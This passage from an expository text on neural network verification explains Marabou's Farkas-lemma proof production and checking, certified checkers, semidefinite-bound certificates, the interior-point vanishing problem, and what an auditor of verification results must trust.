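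Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output conditions hold only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that proved the property. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a checkable proof for every UNSAT answer.

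### Farkas' lemma and Marabou's proofs

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce such proofs. As far as they knew, no other neural network verifier could do this at the time.

Their worked example has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first hidden neuron receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂. Suppose the search has made this neuron inactive, so b₁ is at most 0. We can rewrite the equation as

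−x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0.

The left side has a maximum of −1, at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0. It can never reach 0, so this branch has no solution.

A single equation was enough here. Farkas' lemma covers the general case of linear equations with an upper and a lower limit on each variable. If no solution exists within those limits, some weighted sum of the equations has a left side that is always negative within them, even though the equations require it to be 0. The weights are therefore a proof that there is no solution, and Marabou can record them as it works because the simplex algorithm only scales equations and adds them together.

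A ReLU network also needs a proof for each branch of the search. In the example, the first neuron outputs f₁ = ReLU(b₁), the second receives b₂ = −2f₁, and the network's output is y = f₂ = ReLU(b₂). The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. One possible proof has three branches:

| Branch | Weighted sum of the equations | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | −1 |
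| First active, second inactive | f₂ − y = 0 | −0.25 |
| Both active | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | −2 |

The last row combines b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = b₁ and b₂ = −2f₁. Its left side is largest when b₂ is 0, the lowest value b₂ can have if the second neuron is active.

Marabou stores these branches as a tree. A checker first confirms that the query at the root is the right one. At each split it confirms that the two branches cover the active and inactive states of one neuron, and at each leaf it computes the weighted sum and its largest value. Marabou also derives many bounds during the search. For each variable, it keeps one list of weights for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, so the proof doesn't need to record every intermediate step. Some bounds follow from the ReLU rather than the equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too.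 Marabou stores these bounds as lemmas, and the checker accepts them only if they follow a rule on a fixed list.

The check does not depend on how Marabou found the weights. A rounding error in the search may produce weights that fail the check, but it cannot make a checker that uses exact arithmetic accept a false contradiction.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, four properties on each of the 45 aircraft networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted over 99.99% of the leaves and rejected 77. Because one bad leaf makes a proof incomplete, only 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full. Isac and colleagues then ran cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, on the 77 rejected leaves. It found each one unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's UNSAT results were right even where its proofs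 were flawed.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The greater drawback is that Marabou has to switch off some features. Wu and colleagues report that version 2.0 could not produce proofs in its parallel mode, and the clause-learning work could not use DeepPoly-style bounds for a similar reason. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) used only four competition benchmarks, including the aircraft networks, because proof-producing Marabou could not reasonably handle the others.

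### A checker with a proof of its own

The 2022 checker is much simpler than Marabou and avoids division, which makes its calculations more stable. But it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also be wrong.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement proof checker called Imarabou. It calculates with exact numbers and is written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that can both run a program and prove theorems about it. The researchers proved in Imandra that if weights pass the test at a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved several properties of how the program handles the tree, but left a proof of the complete checker for later.

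Exact arithmetic is slow. An early prototype, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker to check aircraft proofs in full. It took only about twice as long when it skipped the lemmas, but an unchecked lemma may contain the mistake the checker is meant to catch. In 2024, Desmartin and colleagues still found a trade-off between reliability and speed, and expected better data structures to help.

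### Checking a semidefinite bound

Like Farkas weights, the dual variables of a semidefinite program let an outsider check a result without trusting the solver. Any choice of them gives a valid bound, however the solver found them and whether or not it finished. The outsider can rebuild the matrix M − diag(a) from the network's weights and the dual variables, then recompute the bound. The only hard part is computing the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and an upper bound on it is enough.

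The matrix P that a solver returns for the original problem cannot serve as a certificate, because its value may be below the maximum being sought.

The Lanczos algorithm has the same weakness because it approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early can make the "upper bound" too low. The two-input network from the earlier sections gives an extreme case. With all the a's set to 0, the largest eigenvalue is √6, or about 2.45, and the dual formula gives a valid bound of 3.06 on the steepness. But if Lanczos starts from the vector with a 1 in the position of t₂ and zeros elsewhere, the largest eigenvalue it can find in exact arithmetic is √2, or about 1.41. The formula then gives 1.77, which is below the true maximum of 2. A random starting vector makes this failure very unlikely, but stopping early can still cause smaller errors of the same kind.

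Published methods handle this problem in different ways. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their training bounds with full solutions of the semidefinite programs. For the memory-efficient solver of 2020, every reported eigenvalue was recalculated with a non-iterative method. The recalculation also has rounding error, but it is normally tiny, and a small margin can cover it. Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses Gershgorin's row totals, the largest of which is never below the largest eigenvalue. In the two-input example that total is 4, which gives a safe but loose bound of 5. The original SDP-CROWN formula contains no eigenvalue.

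For the second certificate, an outsider also has to check the limits on the hidden neurons. Recomputing interval limits takes only a few lines of code, but recomputing those from CROWN takes a longer program, which may contain mistakes like the one in the pooling layers.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Standard semidefinite solvers work in the interior of the set of allowed matrices, where every eigenvalue is strictly positive. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that this interior tends to disappear as networks get deeper. The solver may then be unable to confirm that it has found the optimum, or may return a wrong value.

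For digit networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix could be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. This maximum was practically zero from ten layers on. Even a solver using 512-bit numbers finished only 18% of the eigenvalue calculations at ten layers and none at sixteen.

A single neuron can cause the failure. If its upper limit is 0, its squared value must also be 0, which puts a zero on the diagonal of P and forces the smallest eigenvalue to 0. Very small incoming weights have a similar effect. A program can remove neurons that are always inactive beforehand, but the quick bounds used for this don't find all of them.

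Ueda and colleagues tested five remedies on full-size digit images with an ordinary-precision solver. Scaling the matrix, scaling the network's weights, and replacing the ReLU constraints with looser ones based on a "leaky" ReLU all solved 8% or less of the problems at ten layers. The table shows the share solved by the 2018 relaxation and by the two remedies that worked:

| Layers | 2018 relaxation | ReLU equations relaxed by 0.01 | No limits on hidden neurons |
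|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Removing the limits on hidden neurons worked best, and Ueda and colleagues report that it loosened the bound only slightly. They conclude that these limits do more harm than good. In the 2018 experiments, however, removing the same limits raised the certified error above 90%. Both results may be right, because Ueda and colleagues used very narrow networks, compared bounds only on problems that every method had solved (few of which had ten or more layers), and did not measure certified error. A program without the limits may be easy to solve but prove little about a wider network.

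A checked certificate is sound even if the solver breaks down, because the solver's last dual variables still give a valid bound once someone has recomputed the eigenvalue. That bound may be too loose to use.

### What an outsider has to trust

An auditor who didn't run the verifier can recheck each kind of result in a different way:

| Result | What the auditor recomputes | What the auditor still has to trust |
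|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | One run of the network | The software that runs the network |
| UNSAT without a proof | The whole search | The verifier, including its rounding |
| UNSAT with a Marabou proof | The splits, the lemmas and a weighted sum at each leaf | The checker and Marabou's preprocessing |
| Semidefinite certificate | The matrix, its largest eigenvalue and any limits on hidden neurons | The programs that compute them |

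Preprocessing is on the list because the 2022 version of Marabou simplified each query before it began to record the proof. The proof therefore applies to the simplified query, and a mistake in the simplification would go unnoticed.

A semidefinite certificate is more compact than a Marabou proof. It consists of one list of dual variables for each bound, whereas Marabou's aircraft proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves each. Proofs for the first semidefinite certificate are even more compact, because 45 eigenvalues cover every image. Marabou has the advantage of an existing proof checker, and a replacement for that checker has been partly proved correct.

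Neither kind of evidence covers rounding in the deployed network, but an auditor can ask for a safety margin. A semidefinite certificate already provides one by guaranteeing a minimum gap between the correct class's score and the others. A Marabou user can get the same guarantee by checking whether a wrong class's score can come within, say, 0.001 of the correct one's. The margin must exceed the largest rounding error the deployed software can make on that network, which a hostile designer can make very large.
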